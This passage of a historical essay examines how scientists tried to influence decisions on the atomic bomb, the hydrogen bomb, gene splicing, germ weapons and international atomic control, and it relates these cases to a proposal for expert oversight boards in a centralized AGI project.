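As advice to a minister, the report had two weaknesses. It rejected a surprise attack whether or not an agreement was likely, but the fourth step called for a demonstration and the fifth for continued secrecy, so Stimson would have had to judge the chances of an agreement before he knew which the scientists wanted. The scientists also said little about whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender, or how many people would die if the war went on. They doubted that even dropping the first bombs on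 a target in Japan would break its will to fight, and if they were right, an explosion on a barren island was even less likely to.

### The Scientific Panel's answer

Compton sent the report to Stimson on 12 June with a covering memorandum, in which he complained that Franck's group had ignored the lives the bomb might save and the warning its use would give the world. He was wrong about the lives, which the group had mentioned and weighed against the loss of trust. He added that the Scientific Panel would consider the matter and reply within a few days. Byers suspects that Compton wanted to weaken the report's effect.

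On 16 June the panel replied in less than two pages, *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). It reported that scientists disagreed about how to use the bomb. Some wanted a purely technical demonstration, while others stressed the chance to save American lives. The panel was closer to the second group, could propose no demonstration likely to end the war, and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". It also recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before it was used and asking how they might cooperate. In July Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force.

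In their last paragraph, Compton and colleagues claimed no "special competence" in political, social or military problems, although they had just answered one. Physicists could judge whether a demonstration bomb might fail, but they knew no more than Franck did about how Japan's leaders would react to a successful one. The Interim Committee nevertheless received what looked like an expert finding, and on 21 June it confirmed its earlier recommendation.

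The panel may have been right that a demonstration would not work. Ord reports that its members considered many suggestions and gave up reluctantly. They also made a respectable argument that preventing future wars mattered more than abolishing one weapon. But they were badly placed to review a dissent, because they had attended the Interim Committee's discussions on 31 May, the day before it recommended using the bomb, and Oppenheimer, Lawrence and Compton each ran a laboratory that was helping to make the bomb.

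### The Chicago poll

In July Compton asked the Chicago laboratory to poll its scientists. The counts come from Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*.

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the way most effective in forcing a prompt surrender at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
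| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it as a weapon | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the work as secret as possible and do not use the bomb in this war | 3 | 2% |

Daniels left out one outlying laboratory and the patent staff, and about two-thirds of the remaining academics voted. Opponents of immediate use could say that the scientists wanted something milder, since about 85 per cent rejected the first option. Supporters could reply that 87 per cent chose one of the first three options, all of which allowed full use in the end.

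The poll's most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan", was also the least clear. It might mean an explosion over an empty bay, an attack on a naval base, or a bomb on one city followed by a pause. Anyone who wanted the poll to influence the decision should have asked whether the first bomb might kill civilians.

### Szilard's petition

Szilard had been trying to reach the President since March 1945, when he wrote a memorandum on the dangers of a nuclear arms race. Einstein wrote to Roosevelt for him again, but Byers recounts that the President died on 12 April with the letter unopened on his desk. Truman's office sent Szilard to Byrnes, who thought having the bomb would make the Soviet Union "more manageable" in eastern Europe.

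Szilard then turned to his colleagues with a petition, finished on 3 July, asking Truman not to use atomic bombs at all in the present phase of the war (reproduced in *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*). He sent copies to other laboratories with a letter comparing scientists who kept quiet to Germans who had failed to protest against the Nazis (*Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*). The petition got 59 signatures in Chicago, and he softened it to attract more.

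The final version of Szilard's *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945) is dated 17 July, the day after the first test. Szilard and 69 others now asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the government had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Even then, they asked him to weigh his moral responsibilities before deciding. The Nuclear Museum counts another 67 signatures at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that separated the uranium.

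The softer wording gained 11 signatures in Chicago, but the petition now asked for much less. The Allies published surrender terms in the Potsdam Declaration on 26 July, and Japan did not accept them. Truman later defended the bombing by saying he had warned Japan. Ord objects that the declaration, unlike the warning Szilard had wanted, did not mention a new weapon. But the final petition did not ask Truman to tell Japan about the bomb. Truman could have read it and claimed to have met its main condition, though a signatory might have replied that the terms were not detailed enough.

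He never read it. As Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) describes, Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels. Szilard gave it to Compton, who gave it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who gave it to Groves. Groves held it until August before sending it to Stimson's office, where an assistant marked it secret and filed it. The order to drop the bombs had gone out on 25 July. (Ord blames Byrnes for stopping the petition. He may be thinking of the earlier memorandum, which Byrnes refused to pass on.)

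### Why the appeals failed

The Franck Report came ten days after the Interim Committee had recommended using the bomb, and the final petition came eight days before the order to drop it. But earlier appeals had failed too. In 1944, Bohr had spoken to Roosevelt and Churchill about a future arms race, and Szilard saw Byrnes before the committee voted. Byrnes disagreed with Szilard because he wanted the advantage over the Soviet Union that Szilard feared would start a race.

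Secrecy stopped the scientists from organising. Byers reports that the Army ordered the younger Chicago scientists to meet only in twos and threes, and that they did not know their seniors were discussing the same questions. At Oak Ridge the Army stopped the petition from circulating because it implied that the project had a usable bomb. Secrecy also kept the dissenters from appealing to Congress or the public, so they could argue only with officials who already had a position.

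The scientists had to send each appeal through someone who disagreed with it. Szilard's memorandum went through Byrnes, the Franck Report through Compton, and the petition through Groves, who commanded the programme it criticised.

Finally, officials who wanted to use the bomb could find eminent scientists who agreed. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded Teller not to circulate the petition, saying that scientists had no business exerting such political pressure, even though he had just advised the government to use the bomb himself. Teller later said he was ashamed to have been talked out of "the right intention". He may have remembered his views too favourably, since Ord notes that in early July Teller suggested that using the bomb might help people see how terrible it was.

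Groves tried to punish Szilard. According to Portside, a news site, Groves wrote to Churchill's science adviser about him on 4 July, while the first petition was still circulating. The Nuclear Museum says Groves searched for evidence against him after the bombing and found nothing he could use. The other signatories had less protection. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, found two later lists that sorted them into "Important" and "Not Important", often with the date they left the project. He infers that officials used the lists for retaliation. Ord writes that Groves fired many of the signatories. The departure dates alone cannot show this, because the laboratories were shrinking after the war and, according to the Nuclear Museum, some signatories refused to do more weapons work.

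### The hydrogen bomb advice of 1949

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to heat forms of hydrogen until their nuclei fuse. Designers can make the explosion larger by adding fuel, so its size has no obvious upper limit.

By the time the government had to decide whether to build a hydrogen bomb, scientists had a formal right to advise it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had moved nuclear weapons from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and created a General Advisory Committee to advise the commission on scientific and technical matters. Oppenheimer chaired the committee, whose members included Fermi, Rabi, Conant and Seaborg.

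After the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, urged his colleagues to make an intensive effort on the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super. The commission asked its General Advisory Committee for an opinion. Eight of the committee's nine members met at the end of October. The ninth, Glenn Seaborg, was abroad, but had written that he had been unable to conclude that the country should hold back.

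The eight wanted the commission to produce more uranium-235 and plutonium and to develop atomic weapons for the battlefield. They thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. But all eight opposed such an effort, because the weapon would go much further than the atomic bomb in exterminating civilians. They disagreed about what should follow, and explained their reasons in two annexes.

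Conant, Oppenheimer and four others signed the majority annex. They called the Super "a weapon of genocide" and thought that the United States should never produce one. They argued that by holding back, it could set an example and put some limit on total war. To the objection that the Soviet Union might build the bomb anyway, they replied that an American programme would not prevent this, and that if the Soviets used one, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs.

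Fermi and Rabi, in the minority annex, called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light". They proposed that the President invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it, rather than have the United States renounce it unconditionally. They thought other countries would probably detect the tests that any advanced programme needed, even without inspectors.

### The case for building it

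Teller had wanted to build a hydrogen bomb since 1942. He argued that the Soviet Union would build one if it was possible, and that American scientists could not prevent this by refusing to investigate. Lawrence went to Washington in October with his Berkeley colleague Luis Alvarez to press members of Congress and officials for an urgent programme. Strauss wrote to Truman in November that a government of atheists was unlikely to give up the weapon on moral grounds.

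None of the hydrogen bomb's American advocates had good evidence that the Soviet Union was developing one. They assumed that an enemy able to build the bomb would do so. The refugees of 1939 had assumed the same about Germany, but this time the assumption was right. The military also made the simpler argument that the United States could not tolerate being without a weapon that the Soviet Union had.

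The Atomic Energy Commission voted three to two against an immediate hydrogen bomb programme. One of the three was Henry Smyth, who had written the official history of the atomic bomb. Truman then asked Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, to advise him. They saw him on 31 January 1950 for about seven minutes. By participants' accounts, he asked whether the Russians could do it, heard that they could, and said the United States therefore had no choice. Lilienthal began to explain his doubts, but Truman had already made up his mind.

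Calculations by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and others in 1950 showed that the design they were arguing about, Teller's Super, would probably fizzle. Ulam and Teller did not find a workable design until early 1951. Oppenheimer, still chairman of the advisory committee, called it "technically sweet" and stopped resisting. Fermi had already gone to Los Alamos to help with the calculations. The United States tested the new design in November 1952, with a yield of about 10 megatons.

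### Oppenheimer's hearing

Oppenheimer left the committee in 1952 but kept a consultant's contract and his security clearance. In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the Federal Bureau of Investigation that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. The Atomic Energy Commission, now under Strauss, suspended Oppenheimer's clearance in December. Nichols, the colonel who had passed Szilard's petition to Groves, was now the commission's general manager and signed the charges against him. Most concerned Oppenheimer's Communist friends and relatives, but one was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb both before and after Truman decided to develop it.

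A three-man board heard the case in April and May 1954. Teller testified that he would prefer to see the country's vital interests in hands that he understood better and trusted more. The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and the majority cited his conduct over the hydrogen bomb among their reasons. The commission confirmed the result by four votes to one, with Smyth dissenting, on 29 June, a day before the clearance would have expired anyway.

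Oppenheimer lost his clearance for more than giving unwelcome advice. He admitted that in 1943 he had lied to security officers about a friend's approach on behalf of the Soviet Union, and the commissioners based their decision on his character and associations rather than his opinions. But the commission had known most of the facts about his past since 1947, when it cleared him. The main changes since then were the quarrel over the hydrogen bomb, the political climate and Strauss's promotion. Other advisers had reason to conclude that losing an argument about weapons could end a career. In 2022 the Department of Energy, the commission's successor, annulled the decision because the process had been unfair.

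### Whether Soviet work proved the committee wrong

The Soviet Union tested a fusion weapon in August 1953, nine months after the Americans. Ord notes that this bomb got most of its energy from fission and that the first true Soviet fusion bomb came in 1955. Teller's supporters took the Soviet tests as proof that Oppenheimer's advice would have left the United States behind.

Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued instead in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could safely have waited to develop the hydrogen bomb. The Soviet bomb of 1953 had a yield of about 400 kilotons, less than the 500 kilotons of an American fission bomb tested the year before. York thought the United States could still have answered the Soviet tests soon enough, and that its far larger stock of atomic bombs would have deterred an attack in the meantime.

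Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bombs, supported Teller on a different point. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness and gone ahead regardless.

York and Sakharov can both be right, because they were judging different claims. The majority of the committee hoped that an American example would limit the arms race, and Sakharov's evidence makes that hope look naive. The majority also claimed that the United States would be safe without the Super, and York's figures support that claim, at least until about 1955. Nobody can say how the Soviet Union would have responded to the pledge Fermi and Rabi proposed, since Truman never offered it.

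### What each means of influence could do

| Means | Who used it | Did it reach the people deciding in time? | Could it stop the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resignation | Rotblat, 1944 | No, because he could not give his reason | No |
| Internal memorandum | Franck's group, 1945 | It reached the Interim Committee after its first recommendation | No |
| Petition | Szilard, 1945 | No | No |
| Seat on an advisory committee | Scientific Panel, 1945 | Yes, but the panel favoured use | No |
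| Seat on an advisory committee | General Advisory Committee, 1949 | Yes, three months before | No |
| Condition agreed beforehand | British government, 1943 | Yes | Yes, but ministers consented |

The committee of 1949 had most of what the dissenters of 1945 lacked. Its members gave their advice early, they had access to the secrets, and the commissioners they advised mostly agreed with them. But the committee could only advise. Ord thinks that in 1941 the government should have commissioned written advice from its scientists without promising to follow it, and in 1949 it had something very similar. Such advice can improve an undecided official's decision, but Truman was worried about the Soviet Union and other experts were telling him to go ahead.

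A petition can also put dissent on record, which Szilard wanted in 1945 whether or not Truman changed his mind. According to the Nuclear Museum, Franck's group became the core of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which began to argue its case in public that year. But neither the petition nor the magazine could affect a decision the government had already carried out.

Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) concludes from the Manhattan Project that scientists have considerable influence and agency. They have the most before their work succeeds. In 1943, Groves could not have built the bomb without Oppenheimer's physicists, and if many of them had agreed to stop once Germany was out of the race, he would have had to negotiate. Rotblat's list of reasons suggests why they did not act together. By July 1945, Groves had working bombs and no longer needed their consent.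 The British government obtained its veto, the only one in the table, in 1943, while the United States still wanted British help.

### Binding votes for experts

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes conditions of this kind for AI. She interviewed experts on AI safety and governance and recommends seven safety features to adopt if the American government brings the development of artificial general intelligence into a single project under its control. She takes no position on whether the government should do so. The feature most relevant to these cases is a civilian-led board of technical experts.

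Hastings-Woodhouse contrasts this board with the Interim Committee, whose four physicists were not full members and whose advice the committee did not have to follow. Congress would give the board legal authority to decide whether the project could train a large model with more computing power than before, or use a new model internally for specified kinds of research. At set checkpoints, the technical staff would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe. The project could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed. As a model for appointments, she points to the board that oversees the safety of American nuclear weapons plants. The President nominates its five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party.

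The Scientific Panel would probably not have used such votes to stop the bombing of Hiroshima, because its members favoured using the bomb. Full membership would have helped the dissenters only if someone like Franck had held a seat. The decision to bomb would also have been outside the powers of the board Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, which should judge technical safety as far as possible and leave strategic use to others. It would have ruled, for example, on Teller's fear in 1942 that an atomic explosion might ignite the air.

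The hydrogen bomb is a harder test. A binding vote by the General Advisory Committee would have stopped the programme in October 1949, at least for a while. But the members objected to what the weapon was for, not to the risk of an accident while building it, so a board confined to technical safety would have had little reason to refuse. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that no clear line separates safety from strategy, and that fear of a rival could make a board accept more risk. Even a law might not have protected the committee's veto for long, since influential members of Congress wanted the bomb as much as Teller did.

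The division makes more sense for AI than it would have for the bomb. The people who warn about superintelligence mostly fear that its makers will lose control of it, which is a technical safety question and so within the board's powers. The atomic bomb worked as its makers intended, and Franck's group objected to how the government planned to use it. A board that could refuse to train an uncontrollable model would have power over the main danger, but not over how a government used a model it could control.

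Her other proposals would have helped the petitioners more than a seat on the board. Junior staff could briefly halt a training run on their own authority, but would need approval from more senior staff for a longer pause. A dissenter could take a technical objection to a three-person panel, ideally drawn from outside their chain of command, and could stay anonymous by sending a representative. The panel would have to resolve the objection as well as record it, and the dissenter could appeal. Szilard's petition would not have qualified as a technical objection, but a similar channel for policy questions would have bypassed Groves. That channel would also have needed a deadline, because Groves defeated the petition by holding on to it until August.

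Hastings-Woodhouse also wants legal protection for people who report dangers, and notes that nobody has tested whether existing American law covers official dissent channels. Oppenheimer's case suggests that the law should also protect board members' security clearances. Otherwise a government that cannot overrule an expert's vote could remove the expert by revoking their clearance.

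## Asking for restraint instead of a programme to build

When James Franck's group in Chicago asked for restraint in June 1945, the American government had spent $2 billion on the atomic bomb and was five weeks from testing it. Scientists who asked earlier, or about a technology that governments wanted less, have sometimes done better. Biologists asked for a pause in gene splicing in 1974 and got it at once. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, urged the American government to give up germ weapons, and in 1969 it did. But the treaty that followed did not stop the Soviet Union from building germ weapons in secret. The physicists who wanted to put atomic energy under international control got no agreement.

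### The pause in gene splicing

In the early 1970s Herbert Boyer of the University of California and Stanley Cohen of Stanford found a way to join pieces of DNA from different organisms and copy the result in bacteria. Biologists call the product recombinant DNA. The usual bacterium was *E. coli*, and some strains of it live in the human gut. Russo's *Another Asilomar?* describes the fear that a common laboratory bacterium might become able to transmit cancer. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had already postponed an experiment with a tumour virus in 1971, after another biologist telephoned him to object.

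Boyer described the method at a conference in New Hampshire in June 1973. The participants voted by a large majority to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. They voted by only 48 to 42 to publish their letter, which appeared in *Science* that September. The Academy asked Berg to lead the study. According to Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma*, his panel included Boyer, Cohen and James Watson, who had discovered the structure of DNA with Francis Crick.

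In July 1974 the panel published its conclusions in an open letter, now known as the Berg letter. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) made four requests:

- Scientists everywhere should put off two kinds of experiment, those that might give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and those that would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria.
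- They should think carefully before putting any other animal DNA into bacteria.
- The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the American work, should set up an advisory committee to assess the hazards and write guidelines.
- Scientists from around the world should meet early in 1975 to decide what to do next.

The eleven signatories admitted that they were judging a potential danger, since nobody had shown that the experiments did any harm.

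Many scientists protested, but National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the pause "universally observed" and the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. (American physicists had withheld papers on fission in 1940, but they kept doing the experiments.)

Berg had several advantages that Szilard had lacked in 1939. Joliot-Curie could dismiss Szilard's request as the idea of two refugees on the fringes of a laboratory, but Boyer and Cohen had invented the method they were asking others not to use. They and Berg were also giving up their own experiments. Cohen later recalled that before sending other laboratories the DNA they depended on, he made them promise not to do certain experiments with it. The request was also small, covering only a few kinds of work and lasting only until a meeting about seven months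 away.

### Asilomar and the guidelines

NIH set up its advisory committee in October 1974. The international meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, with about 150 scientists, some lawyers and a group of reporters. Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to end the pause. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge in England, argued for using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. On the last evening, the lawyers warned the scientists that they might be liable if someone fell ill. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and nearly everyone accepted it in the morning.

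*Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) recommended ending the pause for most experiments, with safeguards matched to each one's estimated risk, and continuing to put off the most dangerous ones. The organisers conceded that the method had no practical application yet, but expected it to become very useful.

NIH turned this into rules in June 1976. The rules set four levels of laboratory security, required weakened bacteria for the riskier work and banned six classes of experiment. They applied only to institutions that took NIH money, though companies generally said they would follow the rules too. Congress considered more than a dozen bills to make the rules law and passed none. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, used material that NIH had not yet certified, and said it had destroyed the results once it learned of the mistake.

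Specialists in gut bacteria concluded in 1977 that the standard laboratory strain was very unlikely to start an epidemic, and tests on animals supported this. NIH relaxed its rules in stages from 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt.

Nobody is known to have fallen ill from a recombinant organism in this period. That could mean the safeguards worked or the experiments were harmless, and the tests suggest that most of the experiments were harmless. Berg's group had asked for time to investigate the risks and used it to do so. But Asilomar is poor evidence that scientists will hold back for long, because they agreed within a year to resume most of the work.

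### Who was missing at Asilomar

Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the pause, so they were making public policy in private. Historians such as Sheldon Krimsky later added that the organisers had chosen a question biologists could answer, how to prevent accidents. The organisers left two larger subjects off the agenda, the use of the method for weapons and for altering human genes.

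Years later, Berg replied that the meeting had little time and would not have reached any agreement if it had tried to cover every issue. He also pointed out that reporters had heard the arguments throughout. His first point is a convincing defence of the limited agenda, but the reporters' presence did not give the public a vote.

Later experience suggests that the organisers could have let in more outsiders without bringing the research to an end. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A board of residents, none of whom did such research, took evidence for months and recommended letting the work proceed with a few extra safeguards. Britain gave trade unions and the public seats on its own advisory group from 1976, and gene-splicing research continued there too.

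The omission of weapons from Asilomar looks worse in hindsight, because Soviet biologists attended while their government was secretly putting the same science to military use. But discussing weapons there would hardly have stopped that programme, since it continued even after a treaty banning it took effect the next month.

### Nixon gives up germ weapons

The United States was still running its wartime germ-weapon programme when Nixon took office in January 1969. On 25 November he announced that the country would give up biological weapons entirely and confine its research to defence.

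Meselson had been working towards this for years. The Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012) says he had encouraged more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against developing germ warfare. The petition, sent to President Johnson in 1967, was less sweeping. It asked for a White House review of policy on chemical and biological weapons, an end to using chemical weapons against people and crops in Vietnam, and a promise not to use either kind of weapon first.

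He also knew Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, from Harvard, and met him by chance at an airport in 1969. The Meselson CBW Archive's *1969*, a list of his letters, shows he had declined a post in the new administration that January, so he advised it from outside. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, he gave Kissinger studies arguing that biological weapons carried high risks and had little use. In September he privately circulated a 13-page paper on the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 treaty against using chemical and biological weapons in war, which the United States had signed but not ratified.

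Meselson was one of several influences on the government. The summaries in the U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* show that Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, asked for an immediate review. Kissinger then recommended a study of the whole policy, which several departments carried out. The public also put pressure on the government over the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam and the deaths of thousands of sheep near an Army test site in Utah in 1968, apparently from nerve gas.

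The study gave Nixon practical reasons to give up germ weapons. American nuclear weapons already deterred germ attacks. Germ weapons were slow and unpredictable, and they might harm the side that used them. If the United States perfected them, it would also weaken its own position by showing poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a large scale. A country in that situation is better off without the weapon even if its rival keeps one.

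Oppenheimer's committee had made much the same argument against the hydrogen bomb in 1949, saying that the existing stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate, but Truman overruled it. One difference is that the Secretary of Defense in 1949 wanted the hydrogen bomb, whereas the Secretary in 1969 had asked for the review of biological weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option of using them, but few people in Washington thought that national survival depended on it.

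Meselson deserves most credit for a smaller decision, to give up toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. Nixon's announcement had left it unclear whether toxins counted as biological or chemical weapons. In January 1970 Meselson circulated a paper called *What Policy for Toxins?* (listed in Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969*), and in February Nixon gave them up too. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* says he did so because of Meselson alone. That claim, made in introducing an interview with Meselson, is probably too strong, but the question was narrow enough for one clear paper to make a difference.

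### The treaty and the Soviet programme

Nixon also supported a British proposal for a treaty banning biological weapons separately from chemical ones. Governments had always treated the two together. The Soviet Union opposed a separate treaty until 1971, then negotiated the text of the Biological Weapons Convention with the United States. Countries began signing it in April 1972. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the two governments left out two important parts of the British draft, a ban on research and provisions for on-site verification.

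Leitenberg writes that the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the country's germ-weapon programme at the end of 1971, a few months before the signing of the Biological Weapons Convention. The programme eventually had 40 to 50 facilities. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes the decision as essentially the opposite of Nixon's decision to end the American offensive programme. The Soviet leaders also meant to use the new molecular biology, which the American programme had never had.

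Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist and a leading member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, reportedly convinced Leonid Brezhnev, the head of the Communist Party, that the country needed such weapons. Soviet genetics had fallen far behind after Stalin backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who denied that genes existed, and the military had money to rebuild it. According to *Yuri Ovchinnikov (biochemist)*, Ovchinnikov won large sums for his research, including a reported $300 million in 1984 for new buildings for his institute, by stressing what molecular biology could do for the armed forces.

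Berg asked for a pause because he thought the research might cause an accident, while Ovchinnikov asked for funds because he thought the same branch of science might produce a weapon. If Leitenberg's date is right, the Soviet leaders approved the expansion before Boyer and Cohen had published anything, so Ovchinnikov's case rested on what the science might later make possible. Leitenberg reports that in 1990 the Soviet stockpile still consisted of older strains that had not been genetically modified.

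The American government may have made Ovchinnikov's case easier to make. From 1965 the FBI and the Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological weapons. After November 1969 they used a double agent to suggest that the United States was secretly keeping its programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the deception ended by the middle of that year. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision. The party documents he obtained never mention it, but they date from 1986 onwards and are weak evidence of what leaders believed in 1971. The people he interviewed also had their own reasons for telling the story as they did.

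Western governments learned the extent of the programme only after the director of a Soviet laboratory defected to Britain in October 1989. American and British leaders and officials then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times to close it, without success. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed. In 2014 three Russian military laboratories were still closed to foreigners, and Leitenberg could not say whether the programme had ever ended.

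Nixon's decision to renounce germ weapons worked as far as American weapons were concerned. The Biological Weapons Convention made such weapons illegitimate and gave later governments grounds for complaint, but it gave them no way to check whether the Soviet Union was obeying it.

### Bohr's appeals

Bohr asked for shared control of the atomic bomb more than a year before anyone tested one. He met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the project and open talks on controlling atomic energy. In a memorandum for Roosevelt that July, he predicted an arms race after the war and said that only international control could prevent it. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) note in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that he did not explain how control would work, such as who would inspect whom or what would happen to existing bombs.

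Bohr's meeting with Churchill went badly. Roosevelt was friendlier, and Bohr left thinking that he had made a good impression, but Roosevelt came to see him as a possible security risk. In September, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing to keep the bomb secret from the world and to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians.

Soviet spies had already reported on the project, so telling Stalin that it existed would have revealed less than Roosevelt and Churchill thought. Bohr thought an offer made before the bomb existed might build trust that a later one could not. Nobody can test that, because nobody made the offer. Vannevar Bush and James Conant also warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, and proposed international inspection. They ran American war research and didn't need anyone to introduce them to senior officials, but they got no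 agreement to approach Moscow either.

### The Baruch Plan

After Hiroshima the idea quickly became respectable. In January 1946 the United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission, with Stalin's consent. The Secretary of State asked a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal for an American plan, and the committee passed the work to a panel of consultants led by Oppenheimer.

The Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946 judged that inspection alone would not work. If countries ran their own uranium mines and plants, inspectors would always be trying to catch them cheating. The report therefore proposed that a UN agency own the uranium and operate all the dangerous plants, leaving countries with safe activities such as power stations. The agency would spread the plants across several countries so that no country would have them all if the system collapsed. The Los Alamos National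 Laboratory describes the plan as enforcement through openness and cooperation, with no immediate punishment.

The plan had a technical flaw. The consultants thought the agency could supply power stations with "denatured" fuel that was useless for bombs. They admitted that a country might reverse the denaturing with a large effort, but it gave much less protection than they had hoped.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" and rewrote it. Under his version, private companies would keep the mines, violators would face swift and certain punishment, and no country could veto the punishment. The Soviet Union would have to submit to a survey of its uranium and other resources at the start, while the United States would keep its bombs until the end. On 14 June 1946, Baruch told the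 delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005).

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order. Every country would destroy its bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect, though only the United States had any. The Security Council veto would stay. In December ten members voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was widely understood as a veto.

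### Why control failed

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that several causes were each probably enough to produce it.

1. Any agreement had to proceed in steps, and every order of steps favoured somebody. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to go on playing.
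2. Inspection thorough enough to reassure one side would expose the other. Suppose the United States needed at least an amount *a* of inspection before it would disarm, and the Soviet Union would tolerate at most an amount *b*. A deal is possible only if *a* is no greater than *b*. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any scheme in 1946 that met this condition.
3. Many American officials wanted to keep the bomb, because their army in Europe was shrinking and they expected the monopoly to last for years.
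4. Stalin had committed himself to a Soviet bomb after August 1945 and disliked foreign inspectors.
5. The two governments were already quarrelling over eastern Europe and Iran, and the discovery of Soviet spies made matters worse.

Muddled policy also damaged the effort to establish international control. Baruch spent months attacking the veto, which hardly mattered because the only real sanction against a country that started building bombs was war. In 1946, scientists who supported international control put more effort into winning civilian control of atomic energy at home than into examining the international plan.

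Stalin's position is the strongest evidence for Zaidi and Dafoe's conclusion, because no American concession on vetoes or stages would have changed it. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his bomb. But he added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his either, so each man's refusal was partly a response to the other's. Zaidi and Dafoe concede that historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American one.

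Hatz's emphasis differs from that of Boudreaux and colleagues, who think the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. They contrast the plan with the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, which became possible once both superpowers could destroy each other and wanted to stop other countries from getting the weapons. The two accounts are compatible. Baruch was asking the weaker side to accept permanent inferiority on trust. In 1957 governments created the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites but does not own them. The essay *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* calls the agency much weaker than the authority Baruch had proposed.

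### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists asked the world not to make mirror bacteria, which nobody had yet made. Many molecules of life come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. The scientists warned that immune systems might fail to recognise it and that it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) describes this as a warning about an existential risk to humanity.

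As in 1974, some of the people who signed the warning had been working towards what they warned against. According to *Biological risk from the mirror world*, an essay published with the warning, most scientists who had considered mirror life had assumed it would be harmless, and many of those working towards it signed after a fuller discussion. The signatories asked researchers not to create mirror bacteria, even in the most secure laboratory, and asked funders not to pay for such work.

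Estimates of the time available vary. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute in Washington, says the first mirror bacteria are at least ten years away, though a determined effort could be faster. A UK Government research note reports some consensus that they are at least decades away, but does not rule out a breakthrough.

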